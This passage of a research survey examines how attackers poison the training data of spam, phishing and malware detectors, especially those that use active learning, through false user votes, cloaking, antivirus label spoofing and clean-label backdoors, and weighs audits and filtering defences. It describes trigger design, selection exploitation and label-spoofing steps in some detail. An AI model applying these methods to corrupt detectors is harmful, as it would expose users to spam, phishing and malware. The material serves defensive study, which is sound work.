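If a share s of the items that the classifier confidently labels benign are malicious, an audit of n of those items, chosen at random, finds n × s malicious ones on average. If n is much smaller than the total number of those items, the chance of finding at least one malicious item is about 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

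The AndroZoo month, with 406 malicious and 3,697 benign apps, gives realistic values for s. Assuming the classifier is confident about all the benign apps, s would be about 10% if an attack got every malicious app through with a confident benign verdict, about 1% if it got one in ten through, and about 0.1% if it got only a single family of four apps through.

| Malicious share of confidently benign items | Average finds in 50 audits | Chance of at least one find in 50 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance of a find in a large pool |
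|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 2,995 |

Fifty audits a month would almost certainly reveal a complete collapse of the detector, but they would probably miss a small campaign. In a pool as small as the AndroZoo month, reviewers would have to audit about 1,950 apps, just over half, for a 95% chance of finding the family of four. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, the audits would take more than three weeks, with no other labeling. If the family made up the same share of a much larger pool, reviewers would need 2,995 audits, or more than five weeks. At that share, a company with millions of files a day would need barely more audits than one with 100,000.

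An audit that finds nothing malicious is still informative. If reviewers are reliable and 299 random items all turn out benign, the defender can be 95% confident that the malicious share is below 1%. Uncertainty sampling can't provide that estimate because it never selects these items for review.

Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem in audits than in the ordinary queue, because almost every audited item is benign. Experts in a deliberately hard test by Aonzo and colleagues had a 26% false-alarm rate. At that rate, 50 audits with a malicious share of 1% would produce about 13 false alarms, or about 26 for each real find. Even a 2% rate would produce about two false alarms for each real find, so a second reviewer should check every "malicious" verdict before it enters the training data.

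Defenders can get more from the same number of audits by favouring items that reach many people, as Google's advertisement reviewers did. An attacker could then lower the risk of an audit only by keeping each item's audience small.

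## How can an attacker get wrong labels into the training data?

Expert labeling is slow and expensive, so defenders take most of their labels from cheaper sources, such as mail users who label messages by pressing a button, volunteers who vote on suspicious addresses and antivirus engines that scan uploaded files. Outsiders can influence each of these sources without access to the detector or its training data. A spammer can open mail accounts, a phisher can register as a volunteer, and anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal.

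An item that evades a detector gets through once. If it also gets a wrong label, the detector may learn to let similar items through when it is next retrained.

### Spam: votes from accounts that spammers control

When a user moves a message from the junk folder to the inbox, the provider can add the message to the training data as legitimate mail. A spammer who controls some accounts with that provider can therefore send them spam and report it as "not spam".

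Spammers have used bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts on the spam those accounts received, which let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) called this vote gaming in *Spam or ham* and found it in four months of voting data from a large web mail provider.

The attack needs few accounts because few honest recipients vote. Suppose 100,000 people receive a mailing and one in 1,000 reports it as spam, which gives 100 honest votes. If the spammer adds 500 accounts to the mailing and has them all vote "not spam", they outvote the honest users five to one while making up only about 0.5% of recipients.

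To counter this, the researchers looked for groups of accounts that voted in similar ways, and identified 1.1 million potentially hijacked accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate applies to all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly suspect 170,000. That is tolerable if the filter only ignores their votes and takes no other action against them.

*Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) described a lawsuit in which Microsoft accused a group of spammers of opening millions of Hotmail accounts and paying people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of the main defendant argued that the messages weren't spam, because so many users had moved them to their inboxes.

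Paid voters may be harder to catch than bots. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of people paid to run malicious campaigns on the Chinese social network Weibo, found that machine-learning detectors could identify these workers with 95% to 99% accuracy. But the workers could evade the detectors by changing their behaviour, and the detectors were highly vulnerable to poisoning. A provider that uses a classifier to find false voters therefore has to protect that classifier as well.

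Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported the same tactic at Google. Advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. There is good evidence that spammers cast false votes on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much extra spam reached people as a result. Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the attempts worked, and the accounts from Microsoft and Virus Bulletin don't measure the damage either.

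Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit the share of the training data that any small group of users or network addresses can supply.
- Run each new classifier on the same traffic as the old one and see how many verdicts change.
- Release the new classifier only if it handles a curated set of known attacks and normal mail correctly.

A per-account limit does little against someone with a million accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits helped create a black market in accounts. The other two precautions test what the classifier has learned, so they work regardless of how many accounts voted. But they can only reveal damage to the kinds of mail in the curated set they use.

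### Phishing: votes that anyone can cast

PhishTank is a public list of phishing sites that volunteers compile. Anyone can submit a suspicious address, and registered users vote on whether it is phishing. Once enough of them have voted, PhishTank publishes the verdict, and other anti-phishing tools use it. The votes therefore determine the labels for any detector trained on the list.

Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (2008), studied about 200,000 submissions from February to September 2007. About 3,800 users cast 881,511 votes. The average of 232 votes each is a poor guide to a typical user's activity, because most voted only a few times and the busiest voted more than 100,000 times. The 25 moderators cast 74% of all votes.

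The counts fit a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values dominate. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who cast more than x votes was roughly

(x / 30)^(−0.646)

By this formula, about 23% of those users cast more than 300 votes and 5% cast more than 3,000. An attacker who took over one of the busiest accounts would have far more influence than if all users voted equally often.

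Moore and Clayton described two kinds of attacker. One votes that their own phishing sites are harmless, to protect them. The other reports real banks' sites and votes that they are phishing, to discredit the list. Moore and Clayton anticipated this kind of vote rigging but did not observe it.

The obvious defences have problems:

| Defence | Problem |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of votes per user | Honest users cast thousands, and an attacker can register many identities |
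| Count only users with a good record | About 97% of submissions really are phishing, so voting "phish" every time earns a good record |
| Exclude submitters who are wrong more than 5% of the time | This removes 44% of submitters and 5% of valid reports |
| Count only moderators' votes | This abandons open voting, and moderators also make mistakes |

PhishTank told Moore and Clayton that it already gave more weight to users with good records. Moore and Clayton thought relying on moderators alone might be the best response during an attack.

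Colluding voters would also be hard to recognise by their voting pattern. Moore and Clayton found 161 users who had mostly voted on disputed addresses. These users voted on the same addresses nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that well-meaning people make the same mistakes.

They found that PhishTank later reversed only 42 of more than 176,000 verdicts. In 39 cases, voters had called a non-phishing site phishing, including eBay's home page, and in three they had cleared a phishing site. Voters may have wrongly cleared more than three, because people quickly notice when a list blocks eBay but have little reason to dispute a verdict on a phishing site that has already gone offline.

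These figures describe one service in 2007, and open voting can also work well. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found that participation in the rating service Web of Trust was equally lopsided, but the service still identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services.

### Phishing pages that hide from whoever checks them

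A phishing site can use cloaking to get labeled harmless even if every voter is honest. The site examines each visitor and shows the fake login page only to likely victims. Crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for detectors and analysts, get an error message or a legitimate page instead.

Cloaking can corrupt training data in two ways. If a reviewer judges the harmless page the crawler fetched, the reviewer will label a phishing address as benign. If a victim has already reported the address, the label will be "phishing", but the stored page will be the harmless one. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites reports of sites that redirect crawlers to the home page of the company they imitate. A training set built from such crawls could contain a bank's real home page labelled as phishing.

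Much of the cloaking comes built into phishing kits, the packages of templates and code that attackers use to build sites. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. It found that 46% of them blocked visitors from listed network addresses, and 24% looked up the visitor's internet provider and blocked certain providers. The blocked addresses included those of security companies, search engines and universities. Academic researchers who collect training pages over a campus network may therefore save the harmless version.

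The same study found no evasion mechanism in 22% of the kits, whereas an earlier study, cited by Nakano and colleagues, found cloaking in almost 97% of 2,933 kits. The two studies collected different kits and may have counted different things. Neither percentage measures the share of live phishing sites that use cloaking, because attackers can build many sites from one kit. Ousat and colleagues also found that 126 kits used virtually identical blocklists. Defenders who obtain such a list can see which of their addresses attackers know.

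*PhishParrot* is a crawler designed to look like a victim. It searches past cases for similar sites and uses a language model to choose the country, type of network and browser settings most likely to get the real page. Nakano and colleagues tested it on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days, alongside a standard crawler that visited from a US cloud service. Phishing detectors caught up to 33.8% more phishing sites with *PhishParrot* than with the standard crawler. If this gain is relative, the most affected detector caught about 75 sites with the standard crawler for every 100 it caught with *PhishParrot*.

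Checking each address took 17 seconds on average, so one browser could check about 5,200 a day. That is enough for doubtful cases but not for all the addresses a large provider sees. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of detectors for malicious addresses, concluded that most still handle cloaking poorly.

These studies measured missed detections, and none counted the wrong labels that cloaking put into a training set. Random audits won't reveal such labels if the auditor relies on the stored page, so the auditor has to fetch the page again through a connection that resembles a victim's.

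### Malware: making antivirus engines flag harmless apps

An attacker can get wrong labels into the training data by making antivirus engines flag harmless files. *Trust Under Siege* demonstrates this with Android apps and calls it label spoofing. The attack targets any detector whose builders treat the antivirus consensus label as the truth.

Many engines detect malware by its signature, such as a known file's fingerprint or a characteristic string of bytes. The researchers added a small piece of known malicious material to each harmless app. It had no effect when the app ran, but engines detected it and flagged the whole app. The researchers placed it in parts of the app that three widely used feature sets don't cover, so it changed the app's label without changing the input to a classifier that uses those features.

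The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged all of them. On average, 13 of the 62 engines flagged each app in this test, although the paper's introduction gives an average of 20. To rule out other causes, the researchers also submitted 20,284 apps they had rebuilt without adding anything malicious, and no engine flagged any of them. They marked their test files as synthetic and had VirusTotal delete them afterwards.

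Detections from 13 engines are enough to meet many researchers' definition of malware. Brad Miller's team required four, and the Android collection that Herzog and colleagues used required as few as two. Chen and colleagues required more than 15 for one of their collections and left out apps with one to 15 detections, which would have kept most of the altered apps out of the training data. But two apps tested individually got 22 detections each, so an attacker who chose the most effective material could probably get apps labeled as malware under the stricter threshold too.

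### What the false labels do to a detector

The researchers simulated the next step to avoid contaminating public data. They took about 41,000 apps, half malicious and half benign, and used 80% for training. They changed the labels of some benign apps to "malicious", trained several detectors and tested them on correctly labelled apps. The table shows average detection rates over ten runs, and 1% of the training data is 328 apps.

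| Detector | 0.1% false positives: no false labels | 1% false labels | 10% false labels | 1% false positives: no false labels | 1% false labels | 10% false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, linear support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% |
| Drebin features, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% |
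| MaMaDroid features, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| MalScan features, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.4% |

Labeling harmless apps as malicious makes a detector miss malware. The false labels raise the scores of harmless apps, so the defender has to raise the threshold for flagging an app to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%. Some real malware then scores below the new threshold.

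The effect of 1% false labels varies too much to sum up in one figure, though the paper gives it as a 15% loss of performance when few false alarms are allowed. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the losses ranged from one percentage point for the decision trees to 12 for the neural network, whose results also varied widely from run to run. At a 1% false-positive rate, no detector lost more than about two points. A defender who chose decision trees would therefore lose little to 1% false labels.

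### Turning the detector against one chosen app

An attacker may want a detector to block a particular legitimate app, perhaps a competitor's. Bursztein describes false abuse reports made with the same motive, and a black-market discussion of how to use Google's systems against a competitor.

The researchers simulated slightly different copies of TikTok, their chosen target, labelled them all malicious and added them to the training data. Five copies, only 0.015% of the data, were enough to make four of the five detectors flag the real TikTok in every run at a 1% false-positive rate. The fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs.

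A stricter threshold helped some detectors. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies, and it took 50 copies for the decision trees to flag it half the time. The two random forests still flagged it in 80% to 90% of runs with five copies.

This attack is hard to notice because it hardly changes the detection rate for other apps. A curated test set like the one Bursztein recommends would reveal the attack only if the set included the targeted app. Defenders should therefore include the most popular legitimate apps, although this would not protect the makers of less popular ones.

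### How false malware labels could reach an active learner

Active learning can give some protection against the simpler form of label spoofing. A detector trained on clean data will usually classify an ordinary harmless app as benign with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling won't select it. The false label enters the training data if the system accepts antivirus verdicts without selecting files first. The 2015 system from Brad Miller's team does this by labeling every file malicious as soon as the engines agree that it is.

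Human reviewers won't always correct the label either, because antivirus verdicts can sway them. Aonzo and colleagues found this with a harmless tool that only five engines had flagged. An app with 13 detections could sway reviewers even more.

*Trust Under Siege* cites a 2024 study by McFadden and colleagues in which flipping labels during active learning made an Android malware detector less accurate overall.

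### Trying to filter out false labels

The researchers tested a defence called Deep k-NN, which compares each training item's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours and removes items whose labels differ from their neighbours' labels. They used three or 11 neighbours.

At a 0.1% false-positive rate and with 10% false labels, the defence raised the neural network's detection rate by 20 percentage points but lowered the decision trees' detection rate by 20. The next table shows how the defence performed against 100 false copies of TikTok at the same false-positive rate.

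| Detector | TikTok flagged: no defence | With 11 neighbours | Malware detected: no defence | With 11 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Decision trees | 80% | 0% | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| Neural network | 30% | 80% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 100% | 0% | 55.5% | 9.2% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 100% | 0% | 62.6% | 12.7% |

Where the defence protected TikTok, it also made the detector miss much more malware. At a 1% false-positive rate, it hardly protected TikTok. The false copies resemble one another and all carry the same label, so each copy's label matches those of its neighbours. The defence also removed correctly labelled apps, which reduced detection even when nobody had poisoned the data.

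The researchers suggest looking for apps that have almost identical features but conflicting labels. This should work well if the original app is already in the training data as benign. They also suggest adding features from the parts of an app that current detectors ignore, so that the classifier's input includes the inserted material. A list of the original developers' digital signatures could also help, because altering an app invalidates its signature. They don't test any of these defenses in the paper.

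### A flood of ransomware variants on VirusTotal

One recorded incident resembles label poisoning of malware data. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates it to 2020 and credits the report to the antivirus company McAfee. Researchers there noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All had the same creation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program to produce variants of a single file.

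Some of the variants didn't run, but security companies still classified them as ransomware. An early version of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, went further, stating that most of them wouldn't run and that the variants had poisoned the data used to train classifiers for this family.

There is little evidence that the incident caused damage. The record doesn't identify who was responsible, give any references or show that any classifier became less accurate. Somebody may have been testing a tool. The incident confirms that an outsider can put a large number of misleading samples on the platform and that vendors may label them without checking whether the samples work. MITRE ATLAS also lists a 2025 malware prototype containing text meant to mislead language models that analyse files, but the text failed to mislead the models that researchers tried.

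### Why one wrong label does more damage when labels are few

Suppose an attacker gets five wrong labels into a training set of 50, or into one of 5,000. In each set, the labels are split equally among ten kinds of content, and the detector gives a new item the majority label for its kind.

| | 50 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels as a share of all labels | 10% | 0.1% |
| Labels for each kind of content | 5 | 500 |
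| Share of one kind's labels that are wrong if the attacker targets it | 100% | 1% |
| Wrong labels needed for a majority in one kind | 3 | 251 |

In the small set, three of the attacker's five wrong labels are enough to reverse the verdict on one kind of content, while in the large set all five change nothing. Five random mistakes would do less harm even in the small set, because they would usually fall on several kinds of content, whereas an attacker can put all five on the same kind.

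With active learning, the harm from a wrong label also depends on when it occurs. Suppose a detector has 1,000 files ranked from least to most suspicious, and the correct cut-off between harmless and malicious is at file 700. The detector first selects the middle file, 500, for labeling, and a reviewer wrongly marks it malicious. The search then continues only below 500, so even if every later label is correct, the detector flags about 200 harmless files. The same mistake on the tenth and last label would shift the cut-off by only a file or so. Real detectors retrain on all their labels and can recover, but only if later labels contradict the wrong one.

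*Trust Under Siege* offers some experimental support. It repeated its test with only 800 training apps and mislabeled eight of them, again 1%.

| Drebin detector, 0.1% false-positive rate | Detection lost to 8 false labels in 800 | Detection lost to 328 false labels in about 33,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Decision trees | 5.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Neural network | 20.4 points | 11.6 points |

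Eight wrong labels in the small set did more damage than 328 in the large one. All three detectors showed this pattern, but the exact differences mean little because the results varied so much between runs, by 10 to 28 points in the small set.

Working detectors usually have far more than 50 labels. Chen and colleagues started with more than 30,000 and added 50 or more a month, so five wrong labels would be less than 0.02% of the total. But the latest batch may contain the only labels for a new malware family. Chen and colleagues' detector, for example, improved sharply once reviewers had labelled some apps from the Mecor family. If those labels had been wrong, the detector would probably have kept missing the family.

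Some systems also give reviewers' labels extra weight. Brad Miller's team gave ten times the normal weight to each file that a reviewer marked benign, so an attacker who fooled a reviewer once would gain as much as they would from ten ordinary wrong labels.

### What more reliable labels cost

Trained reviewers make fewer mistakes than the public, and an outsider can't simply register and vote alongside them. On PhishTank, voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, but just over 1% of those from moderators. Trained staff were also faster when Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a company whose employees checked suspicious sites. The company confirmed an address eight seconds after receiving it, on average, about 16 hours sooner than PhishTank's voters. The average is so short probably because the same employee found and confirmed many of the sites in one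 step, so it doesn't measure the time needed to judge a page.

Checking phishing submissions can be manageable if reviewers don't see the same attack repeatedly. One criminal gang's sites accounted for 60% of PhishTank's submissions, and volunteers cast more than 550,000 votes on them. Grouping duplicates would have reduced the 200,000 submissions to about 79,000, or roughly 325 a day. If each took a minute, one person could check a day's submissions in about five and a half hours. Today's volumes may be much higher, and trained reviewers can still mislabel a cloaked page.

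Checking malware takes longer. Experts in the study by Aonzo and colleagues averaged 87 seconds per file. At that rate, checking all 33,000 training apps in *Trust Under Siege* would take about 800 hours, or 100 working days. Some labels would still be wrong, because experts make mistakes too.

A quicker option is to review only the apps that engines label malicious but a classifier labels benign. The defender would train the classifier on one part of the data and apply it to the rest, so that it isn't used on apps it was trained on. If it performed like the decision trees at a 1% false-positive rate, it would disagree with the engines on about 570 real pieces of malware and nearly all of the 328 falsely labelled apps. Experts could check these roughly 900 apps in about 22 hours. Nobody has tested this method against label spoofing, and it would probably fail against the TikTok attack, because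 a classifier trained on some of the copies would label the others malicious.

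## How can correctly labelled items still corrupt the detector?

Label spoofing and false votes work only if a person or an antivirus engine mislabels an item. A clean-label backdoor works even when reviewers correctly label the planted items harmless, because the classifier still learns to treat the attacker's hidden pattern as a sign of harmlessness. A label records an item's class but not the reason for it, so the reviewer cannot stop the classifier from relying on the attacker's pattern.

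Against an active learner, the attack has three requirements:

- Selection: the system must choose the planted items for review.
- Labelling: the reviewer must notice nothing wrong and give the items their correct label.
- Learning: the retrained classifier must link the pattern with that label.

Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, gave the first full demonstration of an attack built to meet all three. Their example is a classifier that blocks racist advertisements. An attacker uploads ordinary advertisements with a faint pattern, and reviewers mark them acceptable. After the classifier is retrained on them, the attacker can add the same pattern to any racist advertisement to get it past the classifier.

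Most research on clean-label attacks assumes that every planted item enters the training data. An active learner leaves most items unlabelled, so a pattern that works in other attacks may fail against it. For example, a photograph of a cat with a small square in one corner is still obviously a cat, and an active learner won't select it for labelling if its classifier already recognises the cat with confidence.

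### Why uncertain items make the pattern easier to learn

Suppose a detector uses logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features a file has. A total of 0 corresponds to a 0.5 probability of being malicious, and a total of 2.94 to a probability of 0.95. If retraining gives the pattern a weight of −4, adding it to a file with a total of 2.94 lowers the total to −1.06. The probability drops to 0.26, and the detector passes the file.

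During training, each labelled file with the pattern moves the pattern's weight in proportion to

p − y

where p is the detector's current probability that the file is malicious, and y is 1 for a malicious label and 0 for a benign one. A benign file with a score of 0.02 hardly moves the weight, because the detector already has the right answer. A benign file with a score of 0.5 moves it 25 times as far at the first step. Uncertainty sampling picks files with scores near 0.5, so the planted files that get through selection tend to be the ones that do the most damage.

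### What the Double-Cross attacker needs to know

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained a program to generate faint patterns that made the target classifier's predictions uncertain. They put the same pattern on every planted image so that the classifier would learn it. They compared two attackers, neither of whom could see inside the classifier or change a label.

| | Grey-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
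|---|---|---|
| Response to a query | A probability for every class | Only the predicted class |
| Knows the selection rule | Yes | No |
| How the attacker predicts selection | Calculates the margin | Assumes that the classifier is unsure about images it gets wrong |

Both attacks worked. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the retrained classifier gave marked images the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time and lost no accuracy on other images.

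One of these attacks used 778 planted images, all belonging to the target class. They made up less than 0.1% of the training data but equalled about 60% of an average ImageNet class, which has about 1,280 images. Reaching that share of a malware detector's benign examples would take a very large number of files, although the malware experiments below succeeded with a much smaller share.

The black-box attack succeeded less often on small images, where a pattern is harder to hide. Its success rate was 68% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 48% on SVHN, a set of house-number images, even after 50 rounds of retraining.

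Attackers can plant images over several rounds. Planting 256 images in each of two rounds worked better than planting 512 in one. Attackers can also put a faint pattern on the images that reviewers will see and use a stronger version later.

The main practical obstacle is that designing a pattern took up to about 520,000 queries, which a provider could notice or limit. Stopping earlier didn't necessarily weaken the backdoor, but it made the pattern easier to see.

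### Testing the attack on human reviewers

In June 2020, the researchers tested their images on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that helps customers train models and pays people to label data. They attacked only their own model. Three workers judged each of the 1,000 images, 210 of which were altered.

By default, the service sends an image to workers if the margin between its two most likely classes is below 0.5. The researchers designed their patterns for a stricter limit of 0.3, so all the altered images qualified. Workers gave 98.1% of these the label the attacker wanted, compared with 99.1% of the unaltered images. They marked the other four altered images "unsure".

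The trial tested selection and labelling. For the learning step, the researchers relied on their earlier experiments with the same images. The workers also had an easy task, since they chose from five classes and nobody warned them about manipulated images. Reviewers can see the pattern if they zoom in, but a warning would be hard to word because attackers can change how the pattern looks.

### How much of the success comes from selection

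Zhi and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model. Their attack, ALA, starts with images the model is already uncertain about. It adds a pattern to each image, then adjusts the image so that the model stays uncertain. In their experiments, the system labelled 10% of the pool over ten rounds.

They also ran the attack against random selection, which shows how much the selection rule contributed. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with 0.5% of the pool planted.

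| Selection rule | Planted images labelled, unadjusted | Planted images labelled, adjusted | Backdoor success, unadjusted | Backdoor success, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

When images were selected by least confidence, almost half of those labelled in the first round were planted. Over all ten rounds, planted images made up about 4.8% of the new training data, compared with 0.4% under random selection, so least confidence multiplied the attacker's share by 11.

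The attack's best result, 94% success, came on the house-number images with 1% of the pool planted. Active learning's selection accounted for little of that success, because the same attack reached 84% when the system chose images at random. The difference was much larger on CIFAR-10 with 1% planted, where the attack succeeded 52% of the time with active learning and 20% with random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the rates were 35% and 22%.

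Margin selection resisted the attack better because the researchers had adjusted the images to raise entropy. It wouldn't give a two-class detector this protection, because with two classes all three uncertainty measures rank items in the same order.

The classifier may not learn the pattern even when the planted images are selected. With a different pattern on the house numbers, entropy and least confidence selected 67% and 69% of the planted images, but the backdoor worked only 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes.

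ALA also depends on having the exact target model. When the researchers prepared the images on a different model, the images' selection rate and the attack's success rate fell to about the level of random selection, because models can perform equally well but be uncertain about different items. The black-box attacker in Double-Cross avoided this by querying the target model directly. That attacker didn't need the model's scores, so limiting queries may protect a detector better than hiding its scores.

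In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis on image classifiers, Mendez (2025) found that attacks consistently worked better when the attacker altered items after the system had selected them rather than before. Even then, the success of clean-label attacks depended heavily on how many poisoned items entered each round. Outsiders can rarely alter items after selection, however.

### Correct labels that contradict one another

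Many small classifiers rely on a feature extractor, a large ready-made model that turns an image or sound into a list of numbers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) attacked such a system knowing only which public extractor it used, not the classifier built on top of it or the selection rule.

The attackers made small changes to pictures of different things so that the extractor produced almost the same features for all of them. Reviewers correctly labelled one picture a bird and another a horse, but the classifier received almost identical features for both. More labels couldn't resolve this contradiction, so the classifier stayed uncertain and kept selecting more of the planted pictures for labelling.

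In one test, unaltered pictures outnumbered planted ones by about eight to one, yet all 500 pictures chosen for labelling were planted. The classifier's accuracy was just under 35%, compared with 86% without the attack. Accuracy fell less for a classifier with one more layer, from 84% to 70%, although 86% of the pictures it chose were planted. This attack causes general damage and leaves no backdoor, so a defender who tests the retrained classifier on ordinary items should notice the damage.

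### Hiding a pattern in a working program

An attacker can slightly change any pixel in an image, but changing an arbitrary part of a program may break it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) measures how much this restricts a clean-label backdoor. The attacker submits marked benign programs to a public service, where antivirus engines label them and security companies collect them as training data. The experiments have no selection step, so every planted file enters training.

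The main test used 600,000 Windows files from the EMBER collection, including 6,000 that the attacker had planted. An attacker who could set any feature needed a pattern of only eight of the 2,351 features. A detector built from decision trees then missed more than 97% of the malware it had previously caught.

The researchers could reliably change only 17 features in real programs. In the runs they used to test defences, the strongest pattern limited to those features got 44% of marked malware past the same detector, while a pattern designed to resemble ordinary benign files got 17% through. The method also got about 79% of marked malicious PDFs through when 1.5% of the training data was planted, and about 57% of marked Android malware through at 2%.

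Labelling did not prevent the attack. When the researchers ran altered programs in an automated analysis system, every benign one kept its benign label. Two commercial antivirus products also kept their verdicts on these files. Only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware samples still behaved maliciously, but attackers who write their own malware could design it around the pattern and would probably lose fewer samples.

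A human analyst would be unlikely to spot planted files better than the engines do. The experts tested by Aonzo and colleagues relied mostly on behaviour, and a planted benign program behaves harmlessly. The pattern only has to be irrelevant to what the program does, whereas in an image it has to be faint because people look at the whole picture. An analyst's mistake could even help the defender, because wrongly labelling a planted file malicious would link the pattern with malware.

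### Benign files that look like malware

The choice of which benign files to plant a pattern in can matter more than the pattern itself. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared planting the same patterns in random benign files and in benign files that resembled malware. The table shows results for recent Windows files, with patterns planted in 1% of the training data. The last column gives the share of planted malware-like files that an anomaly filter would have removed.

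| Values in the pattern | Malware passed, random benign files | Malware passed, malware-like benign files | Planted files the filter would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Values that occur together in real files | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values from a typical benign file | 2.7% | 67.2% | 0% |

The gap was smaller on older files, where rare values got 78% of malware past the detector when random benign files were used and 98% when malware-like ones were used. The researchers changed only the feature values and didn't build working programs.

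Benign files that resemble malware are likely to lie near the decision boundary, where uncertainty sampling selects files. An attacker could therefore mark a wide range of benign files and rely on active learning to select the most damaging ones. None of these experiments tested this, but it follows from the same arithmetic as the logistic regression example.

An attacker can also create such files. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, altered benign Windows programs until the target detector gave them an average malware score of about 0.85, and then added a pattern. Antivirus engines rarely flagged the altered files, with an average of about 0.5 detections per file and five or more detections for only 1% of them. Labelling these files "benign" would therefore correct a real error by the detector, which is the kind of label an active learner is meant to look for.

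The researchers then continued training two detectors on 32,000 files, 320 of them planted. For one detector, the share of marked malware that got through rose from about 5% with ordinary benign files to 65–73% with the altered ones. For the other, it rose only from 10% to 14%, although combining the method with a better-designed pattern raised it above 99%. Results varied widely between runs. The researchers checked that a sample of the altered programs had a valid file structure but didn't run them.

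The 2015 system from Brad Miller's team could be particularly exposed to files like these, because it favoured suspicious files for review and gave extra weight to any that reviewers marked benign. But if an attacker made the planted files too suspicious, the system would automatically label them malicious, which would train the detector to block the pattern.

All three malware studies, including the one by Xin and colleagues, left out the selection step. Their results may not carry over to systems that use a drift detector to choose files, because Yang and colleagues showed that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

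### Filtering out odd items also removes new ones

The obvious defence is to remove suspicious files before training. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on their Windows data, which had about 300,000 benign files, including the 6,000 planted ones. In the table, the strong pattern is the one that got 44% of marked malware past the detector, and the blended pattern is the one that got 17% past it.

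| What the filter looks for | Strong pattern: planted files removed | Strong pattern: genuine files removed | Blended pattern: planted files removed | Blended pattern: genuine files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files that are easy to separate from the rest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Tight groups of similar files | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Files that stand out along one shared direction | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |

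The best filter caught every file with the strong pattern and discarded about 4% of the genuine benign files, but it missed almost all the files with the blended pattern. Blended patterns can also be effective. One that Utomo and colleagues tested let nearly 99% of malware through, while the filter caught only a tenth of the planted files.

Active learning makes filtering even harder. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that anomaly filters remove unusual items, but these carry the new information that a detector needs to keep up. Losing 4% of the files to a filter hardly matters when a detector trains on hundreds of thousands. But if the detector trains on 80 newly labelled files chosen for being unusual, all 80 could fall within that 4%, and the filter would discard the reviewers' whole day of work.

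Training a classifier to ignore small changes avoids this conflict because it removes nothing. On CIFAR-10, this training cut Double-Cross's success rate from more than 60% to between 15% and 23%. It is less suited to programs, because an attacker can add a large pattern to a program without changing what the program does.

Another approach is to repair the classifier after training, using data known to be clean. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, tested one such repair on a detector of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set didn't stop the attack, but 5% cut its success rate from about 65% to 30%. For a detector trained on 600,000 files, 5% would be 30,000 files. One expert would need about 725 hours, or 18 working weeks, to check them at 87 seconds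 each.

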